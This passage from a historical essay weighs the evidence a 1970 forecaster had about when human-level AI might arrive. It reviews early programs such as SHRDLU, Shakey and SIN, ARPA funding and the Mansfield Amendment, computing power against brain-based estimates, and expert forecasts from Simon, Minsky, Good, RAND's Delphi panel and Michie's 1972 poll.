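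Robinson proved that resolution can eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the stored statements. But the search may take too long to be practical, and if the conclusion doesn't follow, the program may run forever. Even so, a programmer could now hope to write down what was known about any subject and leave the reasoning to a single procedure. Cordell Green at SRI used resolution to answer questions, plan a robot's actions and write short computer programs.

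Work on DENDRAL, a program for chemists, began at Stanford in the same year. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist, and Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist, wanted it to work out the structure of a molecule from its chemical formula and its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments produced when an instrument breaks the molecule up. DENDRAL could list every structure that basic chemistry allowed for the formula. It used rules from chemists to discard whole groups of candidates, predicted a spectrum for each remaining candidate and compared the predictions with the real spectrum. By 1970 it could do useful work on a few families of compounds, such as ketones, ethers and amines.

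DENDRAL was powerful because of its chemical rules, which were useless for anything else. Green's program could in principle work on any subject, but it could solve only the easier problems.

### SHRDLU and its table of blocks

Terry Winograd's SHRDLU brought several of these lines of work together. It could follow English sentences, reason about a scene, carry out actions and remember what it had done. The computer drew the scene on a screen as a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, along with a simulated arm. The sample dialogue begins with a command to pick up a big red block.

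SHRDLU starts by parsing the sentence. Winograd wrote the grammar as a set of small programs, each of which looks for one kind of phrase. One finds that the sentence has no subject and begins with a verb, which makes it a command. Another recognises "a big red block" as a noun phrase with two adjectives. When a sentence has more than one possible reading, SHRDLU can check the scene while parsing and drop a reading that makes no sense there.

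The next step is to turn the phrase into a small program. Each word in the dictionary has a piece of program attached to it, and SHRDLU assembles the pieces into instructions like these:

1. Find an object X that is a block.
2. Check that X is red.
3. Check that X is big.
4. Pick up X.

If X fails a check, the program goes back and tries another object. The word "a" means any suitable block will do. If the user had typed "the", SHRDLU would have needed to find exactly one suitable object, and would have asked which one the user meant if it couldn't tell.

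One of Winograd's rules is that the arm can lift an object only if nothing is on top of it, and the red block has a green one on it. SHRDLU therefore makes clearing the red block a goal, finds an empty space big enough for the green block, and moves it there. The arm then picks up the red block. SHRDLU prints "OK" and stores a record of its goals and actions, so if the user later asks why it moved the green block, it can look up the goal that the move served.

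Winograd supplied the grammar, the word definitions, the facts about the blocks, the rules for moving them and the patterns for the replies. SHRDLU needed no camera because it already had an exact list of what was on the table. A user could add a little, but only by combining things Winograd had already put in. For example, a user could define a "steeple" as a certain kind of stack and then ask SHRDLU to build one.

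Minsky and Papert called such a setting a micro-world, a small artificial domain whose objects and rules are all supplied to the program. In their 1970 proposal to ARPA they compared micro-worlds to a fairyland, so simplified that almost every statement about one would be false of the real world. They hoped to learn from several such worlds and later connect them. Physicists also begin with simplified cases, such as a ball rolling without friction, and add the complications later. This works for the ball because the effect of friction is fairly small and they can calculate it. With language, most of the difficulty may have lain in what the micro-world left out, and no result inside it could settle whether it did.

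In a 1991 interview for the Charles Babbage Institute, Winograd recalled working through the published dialogue line by line. He said SHRDLU would probably have handled a question close to one in the dialogue, but he had not tried to prepare it for strangers to use. A forecaster in 1970 couldn't have known this, but she could have read the warning that Minsky and Papert attached to the dialogue, which made much the same point.

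### What SRI's robot did

Shakey came out of a plan that SRI had proposed to the Defense Department several years earlier. *Research in Intelligent Automata (Phase I)* (Nilsson, 1964) sorted tasks into three groups. The first held tasks that machines could already do or soon would, such as proving theorems in geometry and producing a "barely acceptable" translation of scientific Russian. The second, of intermediate difficulty, included championship chess, spoken commands in a small vocabulary, citywide traffic control, and unmanned vehicles that could patrol hostile country or explore the Moon. The third, which SRI left to later generations of machines, included executive decisions, literary translation and new theories in physics.

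SRI aimed at the middle group. It proposed three years of research with simplified equipment, then larger experiments, and then a prototype. Nilsson wrote that nobody could say how long the later phases would take.

By 1970 SRI had built Shakey, a wheeled platform with a television camera, a range finder and bump sensors, linked by radio to a large computer. SRI's technical reports describe it moving around a few rooms that contained large, plain blocks and wedges. Shakey used its camera to find these objects and kept a description of the rooms as a set of logical statements. When an operator typed in a goal, such as pushing a block to a certain place, Green's resolution program tried to prove that some sequence of actions would achieve it. Shakey then carried out the sequence contained in the proof. Its wheels slipped, so it had to take new pictures now and then to correct its estimate of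 its position.

These reports don't support the picture most people received of Shakey, which *Life* magazine called "the first electronic person" in November 1970. Unlike SHRDLU, Shakey had to build part of its description of the world from a camera image, and its actions could go wrong. SRI made this manageable by simplifying the rooms, so Shakey also worked in a micro-world, though one made of real objects. Shakey was still far from the patrol vehicles and lunar explorers of the 1964 proposal.

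### The optimist's case

In December 1970, someone who expected AGI fairly soon could have made a strong argument from these programs. Fifteen years earlier, machines could do arithmetic at great speed but almost nothing else that people regarded as thinking. Since then, they had begun to prove theorems in logic, solve calculus problems, play games and carry on dialogues in English. The SRI proposal noted that some tasks people had come to take for granted in machines would have counted as signs of intelligence "not very long ago".

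Performance had also risen. In six years, integration programs had gone from matching a good first-year student to solving problems nearly as hard as those in the larger reference tables. Samuel's program had outplayed him, and MacHack had won games against tournament players. SHRDLU mattered most to this argument because it combined language, reasoning and action, which answered sceptics' complaint that every program did only one of these.

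All this had taken very few people. SAINT, ANALOGY, STUDENT, SIN and SHRDLU were all doctoral projects at MIT. If one student could write a program for a new field in a few years, a much larger effort might cover a great many fields by the end of the century. The programs wouldn't have to share a method, since a collection of narrow programs can count as AGI.

Whether this argument works depends on how many fields there are and how much work each one takes. The students had chosen fields with clear rules or, in Winograd's case, had made one up. The effort needed to write a program for calculus is a poor guide to the effort needed for a courtroom or a kitchen, where nobody has a list of the rules. Getting separate programs to work together also takes effort. An optimist could reasonably expect many more successes like these, but could not estimate from the programs how many it would take to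 reach AGI.

### How the four signals score

This signal was clearly present, as new capabilities came quickly and in more than the three dissimilar fields that the pass mark requires. Between 1961 and 1970, programs solved calculus examinations, algebra problems in English and intelligence-test puzzles for the first time. They also began to interpret chemical spectra, and one followed commands about a table of blocks. The signal's weight is harder to judge, because Wang's results showed how easily a person could mistake an easy problem for a hard one.

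The measured trend barely earns a partial mark. Later programs did better on two fixed sets of problems. The number of theorems proved from a set of 52 in *Principia* rose from 38 to 52, but over only about two years. The results on 86 integration problems come closer to a real trend, since SAINT and SIN were six years apart, but SAINT had already solved 84 of them, leaving almost no room for improvement.

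Speed was also a poor measure of the progress from SAINT to SIN. SIN was often more than a hundred times as fast, but Moses himself called this figure "deceptive". Most of the gain came from translating SIN into machine code before running it, whereas Slagle had run SAINT through a slower interpreter. Under the best conditions for both programs, SIN would have been only about three times as fast. MacHack's rising tournament rating was a better measure than either, because it compared the program with people and left plenty of room to record further improvement. But by the end of 1970 there were only a few years of ratings, for one program in one game.

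Newell found that most AI programs shared a common method, a search guided by rules of thumb, and GPS and resolution were attempts to build one engine for every subject. Builders also reused each other's work. HOPL's *SIN*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia of programming languages, records that parts of SIN went into CARPS, Eugene Charniak's program for solving calculus problems stated in English. But CARPS could handle only problems about rates of change, and Charniak still had to write a new program around the borrowed parts.

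Moses saw a choice between generality and expertise. He thought the general programs of the 1960s were solving toy problems that needed hardly any knowledge, while SIN did well because he had analysed integration closely. He reported that one researcher even seemed to think it was cheating to put much knowledge of a subject into a program. If Moses was right, the programs that impressed people most were poor evidence of progress towards a general method, and the general programs hadn't yet done anything very impressive.

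GPS comes closest to a full mark because its central procedure stayed the same across eleven kinds of problem. But a full mark requires a system that nobody has to rework for each task, and GPS needed a new description of the situations, actions and differences every time. This signal therefore earns a partial mark, though a forecaster who thought writing these descriptions was routine might have scored it higher.

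The programs also partly met the criterion of independent testing, mostly because of the work in mathematics. SAINT solved nearly all of its test problems, which MIT's examiners had written. Harold McIntosh, a physicist, used a table of integrals to solve eleven fairly difficult problems. SIN solved the same eleven "after some prodding" and exposed minor errors in his answers. Moses also tested a companion program, SOLDIER, on 76 differential equations from a textbook. It solved 67 without trouble and revealed a misprint in the book.

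Outside mathematics, the tests were less independent than they looked. Bobrow took problems from school textbooks but rewrote some of them in the limited English that STUDENT accepted. Evans used a published intelligence test but described the figures by hand. The checkers and chess programs did play opponents their builders did not control, and they lost most of those games. SHRDLU, the program that did most to suggest a general intelligence, had the least independent test, because Winograd chose both the scene and the sentences for its dialogue.

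## Money and computing power

ARPA supported the laboratories that produced SIN, SHRDLU and Shakey, and few universities could have bought the large computers these laboratories used without help. A forecaster would also have looked at what the programs cost, how fast funding and computing power were growing, and whether anyone outside research would pay for the results. A forecaster who worked at ARPA could have seen the budgets.

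### What ARPA spent

The money came through ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). Its first director, J. C. R. Licklider, also ran ARPA's behavioural science programme. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check*, an unsigned online history, puts his budget for the two at about $11 million. AI shared this money with computer graphics, programming languages and social science.

IPTO's best-known early investment was Project MAC at MIT, which worked mainly on time-sharing, a way for many people to use one computer at once. According to the National Research Council, the project had a budget of $2.3 million a year and spent about a third of it on AI. A forecaster who counted the whole budget as AI funding would have overstated that funding about threefold.

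The table lists the surviving figures. Conversions to today's dollars use US consumer prices, which have risen about elevenfold since 1963 and eight- or ninefold since 1970.

| Period | Budget | Dollars a year at the time | Today's dollars | Part spent on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1962 | Licklider's two programmes | $11 million | $120 million | Unknown |
| Mid-1960s | Project MAC | $2.3 million | $25 million | About a third |
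| 1966–67 | IPTO | $15–19 million | $150–190 million | Unknown |
| About 1970 | IPTO | $25 million | $210 million | Unknown |
| From 1971 | Speech recognition programme | $3 million | $24 million | All of it |

This report has no IPTO totals for 1965, 1968–69 or 1972–74, and no figure for ARPA's total spending on AI in any year. The National Research Council's totals for federal spending on AI begin only in 1984, at $57 million, or $106 million including a large new military programme.

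By 1970, IPTO's budget had grown by about $10 million in three years, but almost all the growth went to ILLIAC IV, a supercomputer, and ARPANET, the computer network from which the internet developed. Together they cost more than $10 million a year, which left about $15 million for everything else. If a third of that went to AI, as at Project MAC, AI received about $5 million, or a little over $40 million in today's money. This rough estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, since Project MAC may not have been typical.

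In 1960 the field was tiny. MIT's AI project was small, and the Air Force and Navy supported Newell and Simon's group on a similarly modest scale. If all this work cost less than $500,000 a year, which seems likely but isn't certain, AI funding grew at least tenfold in the decade. Most of the increase came when ARPA entered the field. Between 1967 and 1970, AI's share of the budget at IPTO, ARPA's computing office, may not have grown, so a forecaster who looked only at IPTO's total could have mistaken spending on a supercomputer and a network for growth in AI funding.

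### One patron with few questions

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world, with most of the money going to MIT and Stanford. ARPA chose well-connected groups without formal competitive review and didn't require them to promise particular results. Licklider had taught at MIT before he joined ARPA, and later returned to run Project MAC with ARPA's money.

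He did look for excellent researchers, some prospect of military relevance, and projects that fitted together. According to KubeDojo, IPTO refused McCarthy's request for a separate time-sharing system at Stanford and instead paid for a version of his programming language, LISP, on a computer that several groups could share.

ARPA had no routine way of finding out what its money had achieved. Eberhardt Rechtin, its director from 1967 to 1970, complained in 1975 that nobody had sent him regular reports on which milestones a project had met, although project managers visited researchers and knew what was going on. An analyst at ARPA would already have known this in 1970 from her own work. Nobody had to show progress to get a larger budget, so a larger budget was weak evidence of progress.

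ARPA also had a reason to fund AI that did not depend on AI doing well or AGI being near. Military planners feared that radar and communications would soon give commanders more information than they could absorb. Licklider thought that computers that worked closely with people would help, and he regarded AI as part of that effort.

ARPA's spending reflected the views of a handful of officials, several of whom had studied or worked at MIT. If ten companies had each examined AI and invested their own money, the forecaster would have had ten judgements to weigh, each from a company that would lose money if it was wrong. The private evidence pointed the opposite way from ARPA's spending. IBM had helped launch the field, but around 1960 an internal report advised strongly against broad support for AI, and the company continued only a little AI work, such as Samuel's checkers program.

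An optimist could fairly discount IBM's retreat, because IBM needed products within a few years, whereas ARPA could wait. Private investors also copy one another. In the 1980s they put large sums into companies selling computers designed to run LISP, and that market collapsed when cheaper general-purpose machines caught up. Money from many funders is better evidence than money from one, but only to the extent that the funders decide independently.

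### The Mansfield Amendment

The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 restricted this kind of funding by barring the Defense Department from paying for research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Senator William Fulbright introduced it that August, and Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, became its most vocal defender. It took effect as Section 203 of Public Law 91-121, signed on 19 November.

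This strict version lasted only a year. In October 1970 Congress changed the wording so that research needed only a "potential relationship" to a military function, and a year later it dropped the requirement. Haigh's date of 1973 is therefore too late for the amendment, though it fits the period when AI laboratories felt growing pressure to justify their work. By the cut-off date, the forecaster could have read both the original restriction and its milder replacement.

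AI was not the main target. One of Fulbright's examples of irrelevant research was an ARPA study of the Gama Goat, an off-road military vehicle that he apparently took for an animal. When the Defense Department reviewed its research under the new rule, it found that about 4 per cent of its projects failed, none of them ARPA's.

The indirect effects were larger. Officials became wary of paying for anything whose military use was hard to explain. IPTO had also begun to give AI its own budget line under Lawrence Roberts, who became director in 1969, and this made the spending easier to question. The National Research Council found that money for the main university laboratories hardly fell, but that ARPA wanted more interim reports and more tangible results. By 1975, ARPA headquarters was unwilling to spend as much on formal reasoning as Stanford wanted, according to a message in SAILDART, an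 archive of the Stanford laboratory's computer files.

In December 1970 the forecaster had some reason to doubt that AI's budget would keep growing as it had in the early 1960s. ARPA's total budget had already fallen from $283 million in 1964 to $216 million, and the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 had limited Defense Department research funding to projects directly related to a military function. But the amendment came out of anger about the Vietnam War and the military's influence on universities, so it was almost no evidence of how hard AGI was.

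### Faster machines

Computing power was growing more predictably than funding. In 1965 Gordon Moore of Fairchild Semiconductor observed that the number of components on the most economical type of chip had roughly doubled every year. The number was then about 50, and he expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970 and 65,000 in 1975. By the end of 1970 Intel was selling a memory chip that stored 1,024 bits with several transistors per bit, so the first part of his forecast had come true.

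AI researchers benefited, though less than one might expect from Moore's figures. The IBM 704 that Wang used in 1958 could do about 40,000 additions a second. Ten years later MIT's AI group was using a PDP-10, which could do roughly 400,000. Memory had grown more. A program on the PDP-10 could use up to 9.4 million bits, 128 times as many as the IBM 701 of the early 1950s had held.

How much computing speed grew depends on the starting date. IBM's 7090, released in 1959, could already do 229,000 additions a second, and the PDP-10 was less than twice as fast. The main improvement after 1960 was in price and access. A laboratory could now have a large computer mostly to itself, and a student could correct a program at a terminal instead of handing in cards and waiting hours for the result. The Control Data 7600 was dozens of times faster than the 7090, but AI laboratories generally didn't have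 one.

Computing power grew at least tenfold in ten years, which meets the threshold, and funding probably did too, so this signal counts as present. A forecaster who thought the field had cost $1 million a year in 1960 would have to mark the signal as partial. Either way, its likelihood ratio is close to 1, because neither the military's worries nor the chip industry's progress depended on how near AGI was.

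### How far the machines fell short of a brain

The level of computing power was more informative than its growth. Nobody knew how many instructions a computer would need to do the work of a brain, but a forecaster could try several assumptions and see whether the answer changed much.

The mathematician John von Neumann had made one such estimate in lectures published in 1958. He assumed that the brain had 10 billion neurons and that each handled about 14 signals a second, or 140 billion in total. If a computer needed one instruction for each signal, matching the brain would take 350,000 PDP-10s. The other two rows of the table are based on the same number of neurons, with each doing more work. The last two columns show how long computers would take to close the gap after 1970 if their power doubled every year, as the number of components on a chip was doing, or every two years.

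| Work done by each neuron | Operations a second for the whole brain | PDP-10s needed | Years if power doubles yearly | Years if it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 signals a second | 140 billion | 350,000 | 18 | 37 |
| 100 signals a second | 1 trillion | 2.5 million | 21 | 43 |
| 100 signals a second through each of 1,000 connections | 1,000 trillion | 2.5 billion | 31 | 62 |

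Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, similarly argued in 1975 that AI researchers' computers were at least a million times too weak. A forecaster in 1970 could not have read his essay, but she could have done the same arithmetic.

The shortfall in memory looked even worse. Von Neumann assumed that people never really forget anything and calculated that a lifetime of signals would fill 280 billion billion bits, about 30 trillion times the memory available to a program on the PDP-10. Few people would accept that assumption, and the figure is far smaller without it.

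In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to design a better version of itself might cost $100 million (quoted in Muehlhauser). In 1962 he imagined first building a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much to match a human baby. He put the cost at about $500 million, but thought it could be ten times more or less. At its 1970 level, IPTO's entire budget would have taken twenty years to add up to $500 million, and most of that budget went to other things.

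ILLIAC IV, ARPA's most ambitious machine, would not have closed the gap either. Its designers promised a computer 500 to 700 times faster than those of the mid-1960s, but even 700 times the speed of a PDP-10 would have been too slow by a factor of 500 on the most favourable row of the table. By early 1970 the project was also well over budget.

Better programs could greatly reduce the computing needed, because a program need not copy the brain. A pocket calculator has a tiny fraction of the brain's equipment but does arithmetic far better than a person. Most of the field's leaders thought they lacked good programs more than fast computers. But even a 240-fold saving, like Wang's on theorem 2.45, would have made up for only about eight of the 21 doublings required in the middle row of the table. Someone who expected AGI by 1980 had to believe that symbolic programs would be vastly more efficient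 than brains at everything, including vision, which computers were especially bad at.

These estimates were strong evidence against AGI in the 1970s and much weaker evidence against AGI by 2000. If the forecaster trusted them, she should have moved probability from the next ten years to the decades when computers might catch up.

### Paying customers

By the end of 1970, hardly anyone had bought an AI program to do work they needed done. Even DENDRAL, the obvious candidate for an exception, got its early money from NASA, which hoped to use such methods on unmanned spacecraft, and its later money from ARPA. The chemists who used it were mostly helping to develop it.

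Machine translation comes closest to an exception. The US Air Force had used computers for several years to produce rough translations of Russian scientific texts. It wanted the translations for their own sake, which counts in the technology's favour. But it had also paid for much of the research, so it doesn't meet the pass mark, which requires customers with no stake in research.

Other products of the same laboratories did find buyers. By the late 1960s, companies were selling time-sharing services based partly on ideas from ARPA's projects. Crediting these sales to AI would have been the same mistake as counting all of Project MAC's budget as AI funding. Haigh thinks the lack of clear commercial uses was perhaps the main reason AI depended so heavily on a few government agencies. As late as 1985, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment described expert systems (programs that apply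 rules taken from human specialists) as the first real commercial products of about 25 years of AI research.

Paid use outside the laboratory therefore counts as absent. This should have lowered the forecaster's probability of AGI by 2000 only slightly, because computers were so expensive in 1970 that even a program that did a clerk's job perfectly would usually have cost more than the clerk. A PDP-10 cost several hundred thousand dollars.

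## What experts predicted, and how many agreed

ARPA didn't ask the researchers it funded when they would finish, but several of the best known gave dates anyway. A few of those dates had passed by the end of 1970, so a forecaster could already check those predictions. She would have found it much harder to learn how many other researchers agreed.

### Four forecasts that fell due in 1967

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon spoke at a dinner of the Operations Research Society of America, and he and Allen Newell published the talk early in 1958. Muehlhauser quotes Simon as saying that the world already had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". Simon predicted that their abilities would grow until, "in a visible future", they could handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied". That sounds like AGI, but nobody can score the prediction,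 because he gave no date.

The talk also contained four forecasts with a deadline of ten years:

| Forecast | What a reader could see at the end of 1967 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will "be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition" | MacHack played like a respectable amateur | Missed |
| A computer will "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem" | A program called SAM had helped mathematicians to prove a minor new result in algebra | Missed |
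| A computer will "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value" | The composer Iannis Xenakis had used a computer to work out pieces that some critics admired, but he had devised the rules | Arguable |
| "Most theories in psychology will take the form of computer programs", or of statements about programs | A growing minority of psychologists described the mind as a processor of information | Missed |

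Chess ratings show how far off the first forecast was. MacHack was rated about 1,400 in 1967, while the world champion, Tigran Petrosian, was at roughly 2,650 on a comparable scale. The usual formula gives the weaker player's expected share of the points as 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the difference in ratings. Here d is about 1,250, so MacHack's expected score against Petrosian was less than one point in a thousand games. IBM's Deep Blue finally beat a reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in May 1997, almost thirty years after Simon's deadline.

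Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 history by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, which says that some early researchers believed a program that captured great chess playing would also capture the core of human thought. Anyone who held that theory in 1967 should have taken the missed chess deadline as bad news about AGI. Deep Blue later showed that the theory was wrong, since it could only play chess. A forecaster who already suspected this in 1970 had less reason to treat success or failure at chess as evidence about AGI.

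The optimists kept making predictions about chess, but they set an easier target. In August 1968 John McCarthy and Donald Michie, who led AI research at Edinburgh, each bet the Scottish champion David Levy £250 that a program would beat him in a match within ten years. Levy was a strong master but far from contending for the world title. McCarthy and Michie lost, but a bet is better evidence of what someone believes than a speech, so this one suggests that two leaders of the field really did expect fast progress in the 1970s.

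### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon's best-known forecast comes from a 1960 essay about whether machines would manage corporations. He wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Taken on its own, that is a forecast of both AGI and capable robots by 1980.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant anything so strong, because in the surrounding sentences Simon was using the economic doctrine of comparative advantage to predict which jobs people would still have in 1980. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in some kinds of problem solving, in services where customers want to deal with a person face to face, and in work that involves rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment.

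Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 100 invoices or dig 4 trenches, and a person can process 5 invoices or dig 2 trenches. The machine is twenty times as good as the person at invoices but only twice as good at trenches. If there aren't enough machines for everything, the owner does best to put them on invoices and pay people to dig. People can therefore still have paid work even when machines are better at every task.

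The passage is consistent with the literal reading of Simon's sentence, because he began his summary by separating what machines could do "technologically" from what it would be economical to have them do. But it weakens the forecast as a prediction of AGI in Davidson's sense, which limits cost. Simon expected people to remain cheaper for a good deal of work, including some problem solving. The fairest reading is that he predicted machines with roughly human abilities by 1980 that would often be too expensive to use.

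### Minsky, and the disputed quotation in *Life*

Marvin Minsky's early statements were vaguer about dates. In 1961, when he was 33, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and added that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. He was more certain in 1967, when he wrote that he was convinced that "within a generation" few "compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm, and that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, he expected this by some date between 1992 and 1997.

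People most often attribute a much bolder forecast to Minsky. In the 20 November 1970 issue of *Life*, the journalist Brad Darrach quoted him as saying that in three to eight years there would be "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and it would educate itself to genius level within months.

There are some reasons to trust the quotation. Darrach printed it as Minsky's exact words and reported checking the prediction with other researchers, many of whom thought it "somewhat wishful" and suggested 15 years instead. A reporter inventing everything would have had little reason to include their doubts. Minsky's published views were also optimistic enough to make a bold remark in conversation believable.

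The evidence against the quotation is stronger. According to two histories that Muehlhauser cites, Minsky denied it as soon as he saw it and wrote a rebuttal. Bertram Raphael, who worked on Shakey at SRI, said Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen, because the team was changing computers throughout his visit. Raphael also said many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context. The article also contains obvious errors. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout, called Alan Turing "Ronald", and claimed that the robot could explore the Moon for months without instructions from Earth.

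This evidence has gaps. Raphael could speak about what happened at SRI but not about a conversation with Minsky, and Muehlhauser didn't find a copy of the rebuttal. Minsky had an obvious reason to disown the quotation when he called it "made up" in an interview published in 1997. But the quoted forecast doesn't fit what he wrote himself. He would have had to cut his estimate from a generation to less than a decade in three years. The proposal that he and Papert sent to ARPA around the time of the article also compared their micro-worlds to a fairyland, which would be odd if he expected a machine with average human intelligence by 1978.

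Darrach probably invented or badly distorted the remark. A forecaster who read it in December 1970 should have given it almost no weight. Leaving it out changes little, because Minsky's 1967 statement already counts as a confident prediction.

### One optimist's dates recede

I. J. Good, who had estimated the price of a thinking machine, also published predictions of when one would arrive. Muehlhauser collected these predictions, which show how one optimist responded to the field's results.

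| Year of estimate | What Good expected | Central date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | 1979 | 20 |
| 1962 | Machines that take over the hardest problems of science | 1978 | 16 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at all intellectual work | Probably before 2001 | Up to 35 |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994 | 24 |

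Good was unusual in giving margins of error. In 1959 he said the wait would be twenty years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This estimate was conditional on somebody building the machine within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. In 1970 he allowed ten years either way, giving a range from 1984 to 2004.

Between 1962 and 1970, Good moved his central date back by 16 years. A forecaster who thinks AGI has the same chance of arriving every year will move her central date back by one year for every year without it, even if her view of the difficulty hasn't changed. Good moved his back by two, which suggests that he had come to think the job was harder. Part of the shift may come from a change in his target, since an ultraintelligent machine is a more demanding goal than a useful artificial brain. But the machine he described in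 1962 was already supposed to go beyond "the baby Newton", so the change in definition can't easily explain all of it.

The direction in which Good revised his dates was probably more useful to a forecaster in 1970 than any of the dates. Good was still an optimist, and he had watched the 1960s closely. If that decade's programs had been strong evidence that AGI was near, he should have been moving his dates earlier.

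### What RAND's panel expected in 1964

Before 1970 nobody had published a count of how many researchers shared these views, though people knew that opinion varied. In 1961 Shannon described a colleague's chart that placed computer scientists along a line, from those who saw computers as "glorified slide rules" to those who believed the machines were already close to thinking. As he described it, the chart didn't show how many people were at each end.

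Some estimates were more cautious than those of Simon and Minsky. In 1960, before he joined ARPA, Licklider reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines alone wouldn't do much thinking of military significance until 1980. He said this left about five years to develop the partnership between people and computers that he favoured and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

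The nearest thing to a survey was a Delphi study at RAND. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) approached about 150 people and got answers from 82, of whom 42 worked for RAND or advised it. They divided the respondents into six panels, including one on automation, and sent each panel four questionnaires about two months apart. Each panel returned an average of between 14 and 15 completed questionnaires per round.

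Gordon and Helmer first asked the automation panel about, among other events, "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth". The answers varied widely, partly because respondents could interpret the phrase very differently. In the next round, Gordon and Helmer replaced it with a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests" and scores above 150. For the last round, they explained that a machine would count as comprehending a test if it could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams.

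| Round | Median date | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 1995 | 1985 to 2025 |
| Fourth | 1990 | 1984 to 2000 |

Each person gave the year by which the event had an even chance of happening. By the end, half the panel thought a machine with a very high IQ had at least an even chance of existing by 1990, and three-quarters thought the same of 2000. A forecaster at ARPA could easily have read this as broad support for Simon and Minsky.

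The result comes from about 14 people, and Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that they were not all equally expert on everything they were asked. Some volunteers from other panels answered too. The narrower range in the last round may reflect the method as well as better judgement. Gordon and Helmer conceded that seeing a summary of everyone else's answers put people under mild, anonymous social pressure. Panel membership also changed between rounds, so some of the change in the answers may have come from different people answering.

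An IQ test is also a narrower target than AGI. In 1964 Evans's program could already solve picture puzzles from an intelligence test, but it could do nothing else. Someone who expected a machine to pass the test in 1990 might have expected AGI decades later. But the same panel expected robots to be widely used as household servants and sewer inspectors slightly before the high-IQ machine arrived, so its members seem to have been optimistic about more than tests.

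A forecaster could have checked the panels' optimism against ALPAC's report. The RAND panel on scientific breakthroughs expected automatic language translators in the first half of the 1970s. Only two years later ALPAC, which had examined the technology closely, was much more pessimistic. By 1970 the panel's date was close, and nothing suggested that it would be met.

### The poll of 1972

The first real poll came too late for a forecaster in 1970, but we can use it to check whether the published predictions would have misled her. In June 1972, Michie met nine colleagues and associates at Villa Serbelloni to discuss the social effects of machine intelligence. Powell (2023), in *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie gave them a questionnaire asking when machines would have "intelligence approximating that of adult humans" and offering a scale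 of five to fifty years. Michie later sent the same survey to 67 computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence, and published the results in 1973.

Of those who answered, 27 per cent expected such machines within 20 years, 32 per cent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 per cent in more than 50. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.)

AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* reports that almost all the participants expected to wait more than twenty years, which can't be right if 27 per cent expected success within twenty. The same page also describes the answers as roughly divided between 20 years, 50 years and more. Probably people had to pick from a few fixed answers and nearly everyone in the 27 per cent picked "20 years" rather than something shorter. If so, almost all the participants expected to wait at least about twenty years, which is consistent with the 27 per cent figure.

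*Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 respondents, so four of the 67 probably skipped this question. The most optimistic group would then have had about 17 people.

Grace gives the median answer as 50 years, or 2022. That is correct if we take the ticked boxes literally, but she points out that the survey apparently offered only five options, so someone who expected 35 years may have ticked 50. If the expectations of those who ticked 50 were spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median is about 42 years, or 2014, and a little over a third of all respondents expected human-level machines by 2000. Either way, the typical respondent was far more cautious than Simon in 1960 or Minsky in 1967.

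*Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), a Delphi study, also contains a table of how soon experts expected machines to reach adult human intelligence. The table appears to repeat the results of Michie's poll. Grace noticed that a widely used collection of AI predictions had listed it as a separate survey. Counting both would count the same people twice and make the evidence for a cautious majority look stronger than it is.

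The poll has other weaknesses. Nobody knows how Michie chose the 67 respondents, and some worked only in related fields. They gave a single date and not their confidence in it, so someone who ticked "more than 50 years" may still have thought AGI by 2000 quite possible. Researchers may also have become less optimistic before 1972, since by then the field had missed Simon's deadline and machine translation had lost most of its American funding. So the poll is a reasonable guide to what researchers thought at the end of 1970, but not in 1960.

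### Five years or five hundred

On 21 April 1972, McCarthy wrote to Michie to set out what he would say at the upcoming meeting at Villa Serbelloni. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but he said nobody knew how long it would take. The time needed "may be five hundred years, but it may be only five years". He wrote that some fundamental discoveries were still to come and that most likely nobody had identified the fundamental problems yet. He added that it might take a stroke of genius like Newton's or Einstein's.

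This letter is five years older than the earliest version of the remark that Muehlhauser found, in a 1977 article. Muehlhauser wasn't sure that McCarthy had held such a view around 1970, and suspected that in the field's first years McCarthy had been about as optimistic as Simon and Minsky. The letter was written 16 months after the cut-off, so it doesn't prove what McCarthy thought in 1970, let alone in 1963, but it makes it unlikely that he only began saying this later to explain away a failure.

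McCarthy's range of five to five hundred years is too wide to give a forecaster much guidance. If she spreads the probability evenly over the years in the range, the chance of AGI by 2000 is about 5 per cent. If she instead gives each doubling of the wait the same probability, so that 5 to 10 years is as likely as 50 to 100, the chance is about 37 per cent. McCarthy didn't say which he had in mind, if either, but he was clear that the delay depended on discoveries nobody could schedule. On that view, adding up the successes of the 1960s was not a good way to estimate the date.

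### Why the published predictions were more optimistic than the field

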